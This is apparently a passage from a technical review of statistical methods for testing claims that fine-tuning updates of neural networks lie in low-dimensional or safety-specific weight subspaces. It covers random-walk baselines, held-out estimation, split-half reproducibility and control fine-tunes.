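The size of the difference would have exposed the error. If two weight matrices have equal norms and a cosine of zero, their difference has 141% of the norm of either, whereas the real update had about 10%. Rank measures do not reflect this difference in size. Altaf found the true starting point by computing cosines with the base model's mid-training checkpoints, which the developers publish as separate branches. The final checkpoint of the third run had a cosine of 0.995. All seven pairs of base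 and instruction-trained models in the study had cosines of at least 0.99, but specialised mathematics and coding models, which had trained on far more data, had cosines of only 0.20 to 0.60. A middling cosine can therefore come from long training, and only a value near zero points to unrelated weights.

The same mistake would produce a false overlap. If W_after and W_base are unrelated, about half of the energy of W_after − W_base comes from W_base, so the difference overlaps the top directions of W_base. If the top 1% of directions hold 20% of the energy of W_base, they capture about 10.5% of the energy of the difference, about ten times the isotropic chance value. A researcher could conclude that fine-tuning targets the principal directions of the pretrained weights, even though W_after was not fine-tuned from W_base.

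### Training paths and random walks

A second kind of claim is about the path the weights take during training. The researcher saves the weights at many checkpoints, treats each one as a point in parameter space, and applies principal component analysis (PCA). The first two components often explain most of the variance, and the path projected onto them is a smooth curve. This looks like strong evidence that training stays in a tiny subspace.

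Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived what PCA gives for a path with no structure. Their path is a random walk whose steps are independent random vectors with mean zero.

1. Suppose that the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps. The steps are then nearly perpendicular, and they can be scaled to have length 1. The positions after s and t steps share the first min(s, t) steps, so their dot product is about min(s, t).
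2. The variances that PCA reports are proportional to the eigenvalues of the n × n table of these dot products, after centring. The table contains only step counts, so the dimension of the space and the shape of the noise have dropped out.
3. The inverse of the table with entries min(s, t) has 2 along the diagonal and −1 on either side of it, apart from one corner. For long walks its eigenvectors are cosine waves with eigenvalues 2(1 − cos(πk/n)). The eigenvalues of the table itself are the reciprocals of these, which for small k are close to n²/(π²k²).
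4. The variance of component k is therefore proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, its share of the total is 6/(π²k²).

The first component of a random walk explains 61% of the variance, the first two explain 76%, and the first twelve explain 95%, even if the space has a billion dimensions. A simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions agreed closely with the formula. The result also holds for noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, as long as the noise covers many more directions than the walk has steps. Noise confined to fewer directions would concentrate the variance further, and in a walk along a line the first component would explain 100% of it.

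The smooth curves come from the same calculation. Along component k, the walk's position over time is a cosine wave with k half-periods. Plotting one such wave against another gives a Lissajous figure, which is a parabola for the first two components. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, doesn't change the limiting shares, but it gives the first components a larger share in shorter walks.

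If each step of the walk also moves a fraction α of the way back to a minimum at the origin, this pull has little effect for roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps. After that, the walk wanders over a sphere around the minimum, and its variance spreads over many more components.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these predictions with two trained models. One was a linear image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps, and the other was ResNet-50-v2, an image network with about 25 million parameters, trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. PCA on 25 million dimensions was impractical, so they first projected the network's weights onto 30,000 random directions. In the middle of training, the linear model's variances resembled those of a walk with a pull towards a minimum, apart from the first component. ResNet's variances generally matched those of a plain random walk, except that the first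 component exceeded the prediction, particularly at the end of training. They describe this as a random walk with drift, in which the steps share a small constant part.

A small drift can raise the first component's share of the variance from 61% to about 85%. Suppose that each of 1,500 steps has a random part of length 1 and a constant part, the drift, of length 0.05. The random parts mostly cancel while the constant parts add up, so the drift contributes about 1.9 times as much variance as the random parts (1,500 × 0.05²/2).

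A random walk also produces rapidly falling variances and a smooth arc in a PCA plot, so neither is a reason to think that training is confined to a few dimensions. A first component that explains well over the random walk's 61% of the variance is evidence that the run moved consistently in some direction, which is a much weaker claim. Matching the random walk's variances does not show that a training path is high-dimensional either, because the match can have other causes.

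A stronger test fits the components to the first half of a run and measures how much of the movement in the second half they capture. In a random walk, the later steps are nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones, so k fitted components capture only about k/d of the later movement, however well they describe the first half. If the run stays in a small subspace, they capture nearly all of the later movement.

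### Holding out the data that is being scored

In *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023) fine-tuned the language models BERT and RoBERTa on eight language-understanding tasks, saving 32 checkpoints per run (64 for the largest task). They defined each layer's "intrinsic task-specific subspace" as the span of that layer's checkpoints from a run. They then fine-tuned the original model again, allowing each layer to move only within its subspace.

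The restricted models did almost as well as full fine-tuning on the same task, with average scores of 81.2 against 82.1 for BERT. Random subspaces of the same dimension gave 72.5. However, any 32 points span at most 32 dimensions, whatever path they lie on. The subspace also contains a good solution, or something very close to one, because the last checkpoint from full fine-tuning is one of those points. The random subspaces were chosen without using that checkpoint. The comparison therefore shows that training can find a known solution again when the search space includes it.

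In another experiment, they avoided this circularity by building one eight-dimensional subspace from all eight tasks and removing each task's own contribution before fine-tuning on that task.

| Subspace in which the layers may move | BERT, average score | RoBERTa, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 8 dimensions | 70.8 | 60.0 |
| Built from the other seven tasks | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| Built from all eight tasks | 82.5 | 85.8 |
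| No restriction | 82.1 | 85.4 |

Holding out the target task removed about half of the advantage over a random subspace for BERT and two fifths of it for RoBERTa. The remaining advantage is evidence that the tasks share useful directions. This may be because the tasks rely on the same knowledge, or only because all the updates follow the same high-variance inputs. Comparing against a covariance-shaped random subspace could test the second explanation.

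The averages depend on which related tasks remain in the pool. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence implies another, BERT scored 75.2 with RTE's own run held out and 67.0 with it included. The pool still contained MNLI, a much larger dataset for nearly the same task. Without RTE, only about a third of BERT's advantage remains. On CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical and has no close relative in the pool, BERT's held-out score of 35.4 was much closer to the random subspace's 32.5 than to the 61.6 BERT reached with CoLA's own run included.

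Holding out data also makes the earlier chance values usable again. These values are valid only if S and the update are independent under the null hypothesis, which is false when the update helped to determine S. If S comes from other runs or other data, the researcher can compare the captured energy with k/d or with a covariance-shaped value.

### Reproducibility as a ceiling on overlap

A subspace estimated from data also contains sampling noise, which lowers its overlap with any other subspace, including a second estimate of the same one. *No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) examines this in GaLore, a method that saves memory by training within the top r singular directions of the gradient. GaLore recomputes these directions every T steps, assuming that they form a slowly drifting subspace worth tracking.

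Thomas measured how far the subspace moves over a refresh interval, the time between one computation of it and the next, and compared this with a control in which no time passes. At a single training step of the language model Pythia-160M, the control splits a batch of text into two disjoint halves and computes the top 128 directions from each. Distance is scaled so that identical subspaces are 0 apart and orthogonal ones are 1 apart. Averaged over four layers, the distance was 0.725 between the two halves and 0.742 between estimates a full refresh interval apart, so nearly all of the apparent movement was present with no time between estimates.

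These distances should also be compared with a chance value. The squared distance equals 1 minus the mean principal cosine, so 0.725 corresponds to a mean cosine of 0.47. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the model's width, have a mean cosine of about 0.35, or a distance of 0.80. The two halves therefore agree only slightly more than random subspaces would. Thomas estimates that about 39 of the 128 directions are reproducible and that the rest change with the sample.

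The gradient's spectrum explains this. A few to about 20 strong directions hold half of the energy, in line with the small gradient subspace that earlier work on classifiers found. After them the singular values decline smoothly, and the 128th is only about 0.5% larger than the next. The Davis–Kahan upper bound on how far noise can rotate a subspace is the size of the noise divided by the gap between the singular values inside and outside the subspace. When the gap is this small, a small change in the sample can replace many of the directions near the cutoff.

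Averaging over more data helps slowly. If the weak directions were only sampling noise, averaging N gradients would shrink their singular values by a factor of √N. Up to N = 64, they shrank only about as fast as the fourth root of N, which suggests that the weak directions contain mostly real signal, spread across many of them. Thomas concludes that no amount of averaging makes the subspace well defined. This goes somewhat beyond the measurements. A gradient computed over all the data would have well-defined top 128 directions, but estimating them from batches of practical size may be hopeless.

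The pattern recurred in ten language models with up to 8 billion parameters, where the halves were 0.67 to 0.83 apart, and more weakly in a vision transformer (0.53). Thomas reports that disagreement rises with model size. Part of this trend is geometric, because r stayed at 128 while the models grew wider. The distance between random subspaces rises from 0.75 at the smallest Pythia model's width to 0.92 at the largest model's width. The estimated number of reproducible directions fell from about 50 to 21, which is better evidence of a real change.

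Thomas's figures for the distance between successive subspaces during training of Pythia-1B are harder to interpret. The distances were reportedly 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum for r between 32 and 256, but unrelated subspaces in the model's 2,048 dimensions would be only 83% to 95% of the maximum distance apart by the stated formula. The figures probably come from comparing the singular vectors one by one after matching their signs, which would also count rotation of the vectors within an unchanged subspace. Such rotation matters to an optimizer that stores information about each direction, but it is not evidence that the subspace has moved.

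Split-half comparison is useful well beyond GaLore, because it gives a ceiling for any overlap. Suppose that two estimates of a k-dimensional subspace share r* directions exactly and fill the other k − r* at random. Their expected subspace overlap is

(r* + (k − r*)²/(d − r*)) / k.

With r* = 39, k = 128 and d = 768, this is 0.39. An overlap of 0.35 between this subspace and some other reference would look modest, but even a second estimate of the same subspace could reach only 0.39. The isotropic chance value is 128/768, or 0.17, so the informative range is 0.17 to 0.39 instead of 0 to 1.

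For single directions, the ceiling can be used to correct the estimated cosine. Let a and b be two true directions, and suppose their estimates contain independent noise. If two estimates of a have a cosine of c_a, and two estimates of b have a cosine of c_b, then the expected cosine between an estimate of a and an estimate of b is roughly √(c_a·c_b) times the true cosine. With c_a = 0.49 and c_b = 0.64, the expected cosine would be only about 0.56 even if a and b were identical.

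The right split depends on where the subspace comes from. The researcher can divide the prompts for contrastive directions or the batch for gradients, with little extra compute. For the top directions of an update, each half requires its own training run, with different data and a different seed. Estimates from half the data are noisier than estimates from all of it, so the measured ceiling is somewhat lower than the ceiling for full-data estimates.

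### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest recent claim of this kind, that networks of the same architecture converge to shared low-dimensional subspaces "regardless of initialization, task, or domain". The October 2026 revision draws on more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, 500 vision transformers, 177 GPT-2 models and 50 versions of LLaMA-3-8B. For each layer, the researchers stack the weights from all the models, extract the leading principal directions and test whether models rebuilt from those directions still work.

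The steeply falling variances they plot are weak evidence because fitted components always look better than fixed ones. The revision includes a reference curve for independent subspaces. Beating that curve shows only that the models have something in common, which is always true of models with a common ancestor.

Critics raised this point within days of the paper's release. In a Hacker News thread about the paper (lukeplato, 2025), one commenter objected that the 500 vision transformers were fine-tunes of the same base model, and another asked whether random weights would show the same decay. The commenters are anonymous, but the paper's model lists support the first objection. Many of the vision transformers are named after one public checkpoint, vit-base-patch16-224, and others have names that record only a changed learning rate or dropout setting. About half of the GPT-2 models come from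 one account's series named after software projects.

Models fine-tuned from the same base can be reconstructed well from a few directions even if their updates share no subspace. Suppose that every model equals the base model plus an update with 10% of the base's norm, and that no two updates overlap. The average of many such models is almost exactly the base model, and it alone reproduces 99% of the squared norm of any new model's weights. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt five unseen vision transformers from 16 directions and measured an accuracy of 87.8%, against 91.3% for the originals. The informative baseline would combine the base model's own layers with each fine-tuned model's classifier. Subtracting the base weights and analyzing only the updates would test more directly whether the updates share a subspace.

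This objection does not apply to the LoRA adapters, which are already updates, but a shared starting point may still matter. Each Mistral adapter has rank 16. The analysis pools the 16 rows of A from all 500 adapters, does the same for B, and finds most of the variance in 16 or fewer directions. Ban and Ji found that A matrices initialized from the same random seed stay similar whatever the task. If the 500 adapters shared a seed, their 8,000 rows of A would be slightly altered copies of the same 16 vectors, and PCA would return about 16 directions even if the tasks had nothing in common. Running the same analysis on the untrained A matrices would show whether this is the case. A shared seed would not explain a shared subspace among the B matrices, which start at zero.

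Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that the directions found in A and B separately depend on how training happened to factor the update, because the product BA stays the same if B becomes BR and A becomes R⁻¹A for any invertible matrix R. They say that analysing ΔW = BA itself would avoid the problem.

Their control for the adapters is also too easy to beat. They rebuilt adapters from the leftover components, which they call the secondary subspace, and these performed far worse. PCA sorts components by variance, so the leftover ones capture less of it by construction. A fairer control would use the same number of components, with the same variance, from adapters that share a seed and base model but were trained on different content.

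The evidence most relevant to "regardless of initialization" comes from nine ResNet-50 networks, each trained from scratch on a different dataset. Each model was scored using a subspace built from the other eight, so the estimation was properly held out. The table shows mean accuracy over five datasets; the original models averaged 81.0%.

| Variance kept | Model included in the pool | Model held out |
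|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| 80% | 78.3% | 77.9% |
| 95% | 80.9% | 80.9% |

When enough variance was kept, holding out the model made little difference, so circularity does not explain this result. However, the result means less because the subspace was found in a space with few dimensions. A convolution slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over an image, and the study treated each k × k kernel as one vector of length k². A 3 × 3 kernel therefore lies in a nine-dimensional space. About two thirds of the convolutions in a standard ResNet-50 are 1 × 1, so each of their kernels is a single number and one direction spans the whole space.

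Finding a shared subspace in a nine-dimensional kernel space is a much weaker result than finding one in a space of millions of weights. Kernels trained on images tend to be smooth because neighbouring pixels are similar, and another commenter in the thread attributed the convolutional results to this kind of constraint. A test on 20 StyleGAN2 image generators treated kernels the same way. Reconstruction barely changed a standard quality score, but the typical pixel error was about a tenth of the full brightness range.

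Kernels are convenient for comparing subspaces across networks because shuffling a network's hidden units doesn't change the positions within a kernel. Hidden units have no fixed order, so two networks trained from different starting points can compute the same function with their units shuffled. The rows and columns of their weight matrices then differ, and so do the principal directions. Before comparing subspaces between independently trained transformers, a researcher would have to match the units of one network to those of another.

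The paper's theory bounds the error of the estimated subspace by a quantity divided by the gap between the kth and (k+1)th eigenvalues. Where the spectrum declines as smoothly as in Thomas's gradients, that gap is small, so the bound guarantees little. Splitting the models into two groups and comparing the subspaces estimated from each would show how many directions are reproducible.

The held-out split has to match the scope of the claim. Holding out one fine-tune while keeping hundreds of others from the same base tests whether S extends to new models derived from that base. Testing a claim about all initialisations requires holding out every model derived from one pretraining run, estimating S from models derived from other runs, and scoring S on the held-out models.

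## Control fine-tunes as the baseline

Two fine-tunes of the same model usually overlap far more than two random updates, even when their training data have nothing in common. In *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned one image encoder separately on eight datasets, including handwritten digits, satellite photographs, traffic signs and cars, and compared the top 16 input directions of each pair of updates. The subspace overlap averaged 0.179 and never fell below 0.130, while random subspaces would score about 0.02. The average was 0.142 for fine-tunes of a language model.

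A researcher who had only the digit and traffic-sign updates could report an overlap several times the chance value, and might look for something digits and traffic signs have in common. The other six datasets show that any pair would have given a similar result. The overlap would show enrichment over chance, but showing that it is specific to this pair requires other trained updates as the baseline.

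A covariance-shaped null includes the uneven variance of the inputs but leaves out the backpropagated errors, the optimizer, the starting weights and the rounding. A control fine-tune includes all of them. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained image networks on entirely random labels and found that the principal components of the weights still aligned with those of the data. A random-label control reproduces this alignment, so a researcher who compares a real run with it will not mistake the alignment for learned content.

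### What each control holds fixed

A control fine-tune should match the studied run in everything except the content the claim is about. How closely it matches depends on the type of control.

| Control | What it shares with the studied run | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Another seed | Model, optimizer, kind of data | Order of the examples, and often which examples |
| Other text | Model, optimizer, and either tokens or steps | Subject, format and difficulty |
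| Shuffled words | The same, plus vocabulary and word frequencies | Word order, so little remains to learn |
| Random labels | The same inputs | The link between inputs and answers |
| Swapped preferences | The same prompts and the same pairs of answers | Which answer the training rewards |
| Paired runs | The same domain data | Whether the data also include safety examples |

A control fine-tune gives a more precise test when its training data differs less from the original. Nadaf, for example, keeps the same completions and changes only who the text presents as their author.

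Control fine-tunes matched on token count can still differ in the amount of training. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M separately on 10,000 instruction examples, Wikipedia documents, Python code, and the same Wikipedia documents with their words shuffled. Each model's four runs used the same optimizer settings and nearly the same number of tokens, about 1.75 million per epoch for Qwen. But Python files are long and instruction examples are short, so the code fit into far fewer sequences. On Qwen, the code run took 680 optimizer steps and the instruction run took 1,840, and the norm of the code update was 61% of the instruction update's.

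Altaf therefore added a code run with about as many steps as the instruction run. Its update was nearly as large as the instruction update, but the run used 2.5 to 2.7 times as many code tokens as the first code run. No control can match both tokens and steps when the examples differ this much in length. Running both shows whether the choice matters. It did here, since the stable rank of the code update was 9.4% of the maximum with tokens matched and 11.4% with steps matched. Another mismatch remained because the instruction run computed its loss only on the answers, while the other runs used every token.

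Fine-tuning on other data can also change the format of a model's answers, which matters when the comparison includes behaviour. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions often gave one-character answers to safety prompts, and that an automated judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A control model trained on multiple-choice questions could therefore be rated unsafe even if it had learned nothing harmful.

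### What the control runs share

Altaf compared the updates by the subspace overlap of their top 16 output directions and by their signed cosine. The signed cosine treats each update as one long vector and is positive if two updates push the weights the same way and negative if they push them in opposite ways. Both columns average over the attention and MLP matrices.

| Pair of runs | Overlap, Qwen | Overlap, SmolLM2 | Signed cosine, Qwen | Signed cosine, SmolLM2 |
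|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.189 | 0.420 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.080 | 0.329 |
| Code, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.083 | 0.337 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Instructions and shuffled words | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
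| Wikipedia and shuffled words | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.068 | 0.100 |
| Random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 | | |

Every pair of updates looks strongly related when compared with random subspaces. An instruction update overlaps a code update about five times as much as chance on both models, so an overlap of that size with an "instruction subspace" doesn't show that an update is related to instructions. The control runs also narrow the range of informative results. On Qwen, the overlap is about 0.21 for unrelated data and 0.32 for a second instruction run. An overlap of 0.25 would be six times the chance value, but only about a third of the way from the controls to a repeat of the same training. The range on SmolLM2 is much wider, from about 0.13 to 0.51, so control values from one model can't be used for another.

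The chance value of 0.04 on Qwen averages over matrices with very different chance overlaps. The key and value matrices have 128 outputs, so random 16-dimensional subspaces overlap by 16/128, or 0.125, while in a matrix with 896 outputs they overlap by 0.018. Subtracting each matrix's own baseline before averaging, as for GCPO, would avoid giving the narrow matrices extra weight.

The signed cosines between runs on different data are almost zero. Altaf concludes that the overlaps between these runs come from directions that fine-tuning uses in general, not from agreement between the updates. Two updates can share output directions but respond to different inputs, or push in opposite directions for the same input.

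Training on shuffled text gave the most concentrated updates on both models. On Qwen, the stable rank was 4.2% of the maximum, compared with 9.3% to 9.7% for instructions, Wikipedia and code. The model never fitted the shuffled text well (the average loss was 5.4, against 2.2 for Wikipedia), and Altaf could not explain why this concentrates the update. If shuffled text had been the only control, instruction tuning would have seemed to produce an unusually spread-out update, even though its update is about as concentrated as those from Wikipedia and code.

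### Why an unsigned measure misses a reversed signal

Replacing ΔW with −ΔW flips the sign of the singular vectors on one side but leaves their span unchanged, so the projection matrix P stays the same. Xia notes that negating an update also leaves all the computed projections unchanged in a method for merging models. An overlap between subspaces therefore cannot distinguish an update that strengthens a behaviour from one that undoes it.

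Altaf's preference runs show the problem in practice. Altaf ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, starting from the instruction-tuned Qwen model. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. On about 190 held-out pairs, the real run favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, a second real run did so 74% of the time, and the control was at chance with 51%.

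The overlap barely reflected this difference, at 0.28 between the two real runs and 0.27 between the first real run and the control. The signed cosine was 0.084 between the two real runs, 0.040 between the first real run and the control, and 0.001 between the second real run and the control.

Let **a** be the part of the real update that comes from the pairs the control leaves unchanged, and **b** the part from the pairs it swaps, so the real update is **a** + **b**. If swapping a pair exactly reverses its effect, the control's update is **a** − **b**. When **a** and **b** use the same output directions, so do their sum and difference, and the two updates can have the same top subspace. But the updates' inner product is ‖**a**‖² − ‖**b**‖², which averages zero over random choices of the swapped half. Swapping every pair would give −(**a** + **b**), which has a subspace overlap of 1 and a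 cosine of −1 with the real update.

Altaf doesn't treat the cosines as a measurement of the preference signal. The two real runs share 16% of their training pairs, the control uses all of the first run's pairs, and there is only one control run on one model. The shared pairs are a serious confound. If the effects of different examples were unrelated, two equally large updates that shared a fraction f of their examples would have a cosine of about f. Sharing 16% could then give up to 0.16, which is more than the 0.084 observed. The overlap would also explain the 0.001, because half of the shared pairs are swapped in the control and their contributions cancel. Updates can also agree for other reasons, since the two Wikipedia runs on Qwen share only 1% of their rows and still have a cosine of 0.080. The cause of the agreement between the preference runs therefore remains open. The 0.040 is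 also unexplained, because the simple model puts it near zero. It may come from effects of DPO that don't reverse when the labels do.

The remedy is to give the repeated runs separate data. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, build this into their measure. They train small models on answers from teachers that range from one that reasons at length to one that answers briefly, with λ marking the position on this scale. For each teacher they split the training problems into disjoint halves and train one LoRA adapter on each. Let a₀ and b₀ be the adapters for the long-reasoning teacher, a_λ and b_λ those for another teacher, and φ the subspace overlap. They compute

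R(λ) = [φ(a₀, b_λ) + φ(b₀, a_λ)] / [2φ(a_λ, b_λ)].

Every overlap in the formula compares two adapters trained on different halves. The two adapters also have different teachers in the numerator, but the same teacher in the denominator. If the teacher makes no difference, R is 1.

R fell most where the teacher stopped reasoning before answering. Pooled over three pairs of teachers, drops in R tracked drops in the teacher's reasoning rate (p = 0.0035), although no single pair reached p < 0.05. Drops in R tracked how much the training answers shortened even more closely (p = 0.0002). Kim and colleagues therefore take the result to show where the change is, but not what caused it. A control with short answers that contain reasoning, or long answers that don't, would be needed to separate the two explanations.

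R can also rise because its denominator shrinks. In one case R rose again after the teacher had stopped reasoning, because the two adapters for the new teacher had become less alike. Dividing by the geometric mean of the self-overlaps at both ends, φ(a₀, b₀) and φ(a_λ, b_λ), would keep the denominator from depending on only one of them. Any such ratio also has a floor above zero, because random subspaces overlap a little.

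### The safety-subspace study

Ponkshe and colleagues used control fine-tunes to test whether safety has its own subspace. They built candidate subspaces for five Llama and Qwen models from two kinds of update. The alignment update is the difference between a released chat model and its base model, so it includes everything the developer taught the chat model. The safety update comes from fine-tuning the base model only on answers labelled safe. For each matrix, they took the top k output directions of one update as the reference subspace S, with k ranging from 1% to 99% of the available directions.

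They then fine-tuned each aligned or safety-tuned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems, which gave a useful update, and on 4,000 unsafe answers, which gave a harmful one. The useful update is the control. If S were specific to safety, it should be more closely related to the harmful update than to the useful one.

Two random controls replaced S itself. "Random" used the top directions of a random matrix. "Random-K" drew k directions at random from all the singular vectors of the alignment or safety update, which tests whether the top directions matter more than the others. S and both controls captured the same amount of energy, for useful and harmful updates alike.

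The behavioural results did not match the energy results. Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each update inside S, then measured accuracy on school mathematics after the useful fine-tune and harmfulness on a five-point scale after the harmful one. The table gives their scores as a share of the full update's effect. Here S was built from the alignment update and contains half of the directions. The random columns average the two controls.

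| Model | Useful effect kept, top directions | Useful effect kept, random | Harmful effect kept, top directions | Harmful effect kept, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52% | 41% | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 39% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29% | 7% | 44% | 25% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 23% |

The top directions had more effect than random directions with equal energy, for both kinds of fine-tune and in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that changes in these directions have a large effect whatever their purpose. Without the mathematics control, the two right-hand columns would have looked like strong evidence for a safety subspace.

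They also write that the top directions amplify the two behaviours equally, but their scores don't establish this. The advantage over random directions averages 13 points for the useful effect and 23 for the harmful one, and in three of the five models it is at least twice as large for harm. This could be weak specificity or noise. Accuracy is rounded to the nearest point, and the full gain is only 7 to 23 points, so a one-point change shifts some of these shares a lot. Accuracy and a harmfulness rating may also respond differently to a partial update.

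In another experiment, they trained on a mixture with 20% harmful examples and then removed the part of the update inside S. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness no faster, so the projection did not isolate the harmful part of the update. Tests on two of the models showed stable general knowledge and few refusals of harmless requests, so general damage is unlikely to explain the scores.

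The last weight-space test compared the updates with one another. All pairs overlapped more than random subspaces do. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most in the comparison that included the alignment update, while the useful and safety updates overlapped most in the one that included the safety update. The harmful update was never closest to the alignment or safety update in any layer or model. The findings also held for a Llama model whose safety training used DPO.

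The above-chance overlaps are compatible with the captured energy, which matched random subspaces, if the shared directions hold only a small part of each update's energy. An excess of a few percentage points at small k would also be hard to see on a plot that runs from zero to 100%. Rounding may have contributed too, since the models were loaded in bf16 and trained at a low learning rate.

The useful and harmful updates start from the same model and use the same training recipe, so they would tend to resemble each other whatever their content. A fairer test compares each of them with the same third update. In the safety-tuned models, the useful update overlaps more with that third update than the harmful one does. But at 32 examples per step, the useful run had about 625 steps and the harmful run 125. A shorter run may give a less reproducible subspace, which would lower its overlap with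 every other update. Repeating each run with a second seed would have measured any difference in reproducibility.

The remaining gap is that Ponkshe and colleagues' overlap measure ignores sign. They include the reversed alignment update as a stand-in for a harmful one, but it gets the same score as the original. A signed cosine would test whether harmful fine-tuning still moves the weights against the safety update along directions that all three updates share.

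### The case for a safety-specific subspace

Some defences rely on a different subspace from the one that Ponkshe and colleagues tested most directly. The guardrail of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, keeps the update out of the directions that harmful prompts activate, and *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. This works for the collected prompts whether or not the directions are specific to safety. But if the directions are not specific, and mathematics problems also activate them, for example, the constraint blocks useful learning too.

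Ponkshe and colleagues found signs that keeping updates out of harmful directions could also limit useful learning. The main activation directions of harmful prompts and mathematics problems overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some cases more than the main directions of two sets of harmful prompts did. However, this overlap doesn't measure how much useful learning remains possible outside those directions.

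Another reply is that safety has a subspace but researchers have looked for it in the wrong coordinates. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) models activations as mixtures of many overlapping features, a few of them related to safety. Under that model, it proves that identifying the subspace directly leaves an error that cannot shrink to zero, while identifying it through sparse autoencoder features can become arbitrarily accurate. The proof assumes that the safety features exist, so it can explain how a search could miss them but is not evidence that they exist. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) instead re-expresses the model's weights to try to separate safety-critical parts from those that adapt to a task. Both proposals still need a control fine-tune measured in the new coordinates.

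A further test is whether a method finds similar regions when the dataset changes. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) applied published methods for locating "safety regions" (sets of weights or neurons) to ten safety datasets. They divided the number of components common to all ten regions by the number in at least one. Most ratios were between 0.28 and 0.72, which they call low to moderate.

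These ratios are far above chance, so the methods clearly find something reproducible. If each region held a random 1% of the weights, two regions would have a ratio of 0.005, and ten would have almost nothing in common. The better evidence against specificity comes from a control in which Li and colleagues used ordinary instructions to locate a "utility region" in the same way, then removed it from every safety region. In one Llama-2 model, the ratio for regions holding the top 1% of weights fell from 0.29 to 0.18. The ratio falls only if the utility region takes away a larger share of the common core than of the rest, so the most reproducible part of the safety regions is also the least specific to safety. They present this as a diagnosis of the methods' consistency and do not dispute that the methods have worked in particular settings.

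The paired design isolates safety training most directly. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained two adapters of Qwen2.5-7B for each of eight professional domains, one on domain data alone and the other on domain data plus safety data. The difference within a pair is the change due to the safety data, plus whatever else varied between the two runs. These differences had an average signed cosine of 0.028 between domains, compared with 0.207 between the two adapters in a pair. Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no fixed direction can make every adapter safe, but they leave open the possibility of a larger shared subspace.

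A cosine of 0.028 allows for more common structure than it seems to. If two adapters of norm 1 have a cosine of 0.207, their difference has a squared norm of 2 − 2 × 0.207, or about 1.59. A component common to all the safe adapters, with 4.4% of each one's energy, would then be enough to give a cosine of 0.044/1.59 = 0.028 between the differences from two domains. The paper's average cosines between domains, 0.085 for the safe adapters and 0.034 for the unsafe ones, differ by about 0.05, which fits this estimate. The component could reflect safety in general or only safety examples that the runs shared. Retraining one domain's pair with new seeds and different safety examples would show how large the cosine can get when the domain stays the same.

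Defenders can also point to activation steering, in which researchers change a model's refusals by moving its activations along a single direction. Ponkshe and colleagues accept this evidence, but they distinguish a direction that controls refusal in one model from a subspace of the weights that belongs only to safety and survives further training. Arazzi and colleagues report that their corrected adapters moved activations along a common refusal direction, although the underlying weight changes differed between domains.

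### How many control runs are enough

Control fine-tunes are practical at small scale. Altaf's 18 timed runs took about 60 hours in total on a single graphics card with 6 GB of memory. Most took between one and four hours, and the slowest preference run took almost nine. Adapters make larger experiments practical. Kim and colleagues trained 162 on full datasets and more on halves of the data. For full fine-tunes of large models, a project may only be able to run two or three controls.

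With so few control fine-tunes, a rank-based p-value cannot be small. The alternative is to assume that the controls' overlaps with the subspace follow a normal distribution. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the studied update's overlap must then exceed the controls' average by a certain multiple of their standard deviation.

| Number of control runs | Standard deviations above the control average |
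|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.9 |

In Altaf's Qwen runs, for example, let S be the top 16 directions of the first instruction update, and suppose the claim is that a second instruction run favours S. The Wikipedia, code and shuffled-word controls overlap S by 0.22, 0.20 and 0.17, with an average of 0.197 and a standard deviation of 0.025. The second run's overlap of 0.32 is above the threshold of 0.197 + 3.4 × 0.025, or about 0.28. This result depends heavily on the normal assumption and on treating three hand-picked datasets as a sample of all other content. The two instruction runs also share 19% of their examples.

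Measuring more matrices is not a substitute for training more models. Altaf's 95% interval for the cosine of 0.084 runs from 0.082 to 0.087, but it describes variation between layers within one pair of runs, so the cosine for another pair of seeds could fall well outside it. Random adapters matched in size and rank are easy to generate in large numbers, but they only test for enrichment.

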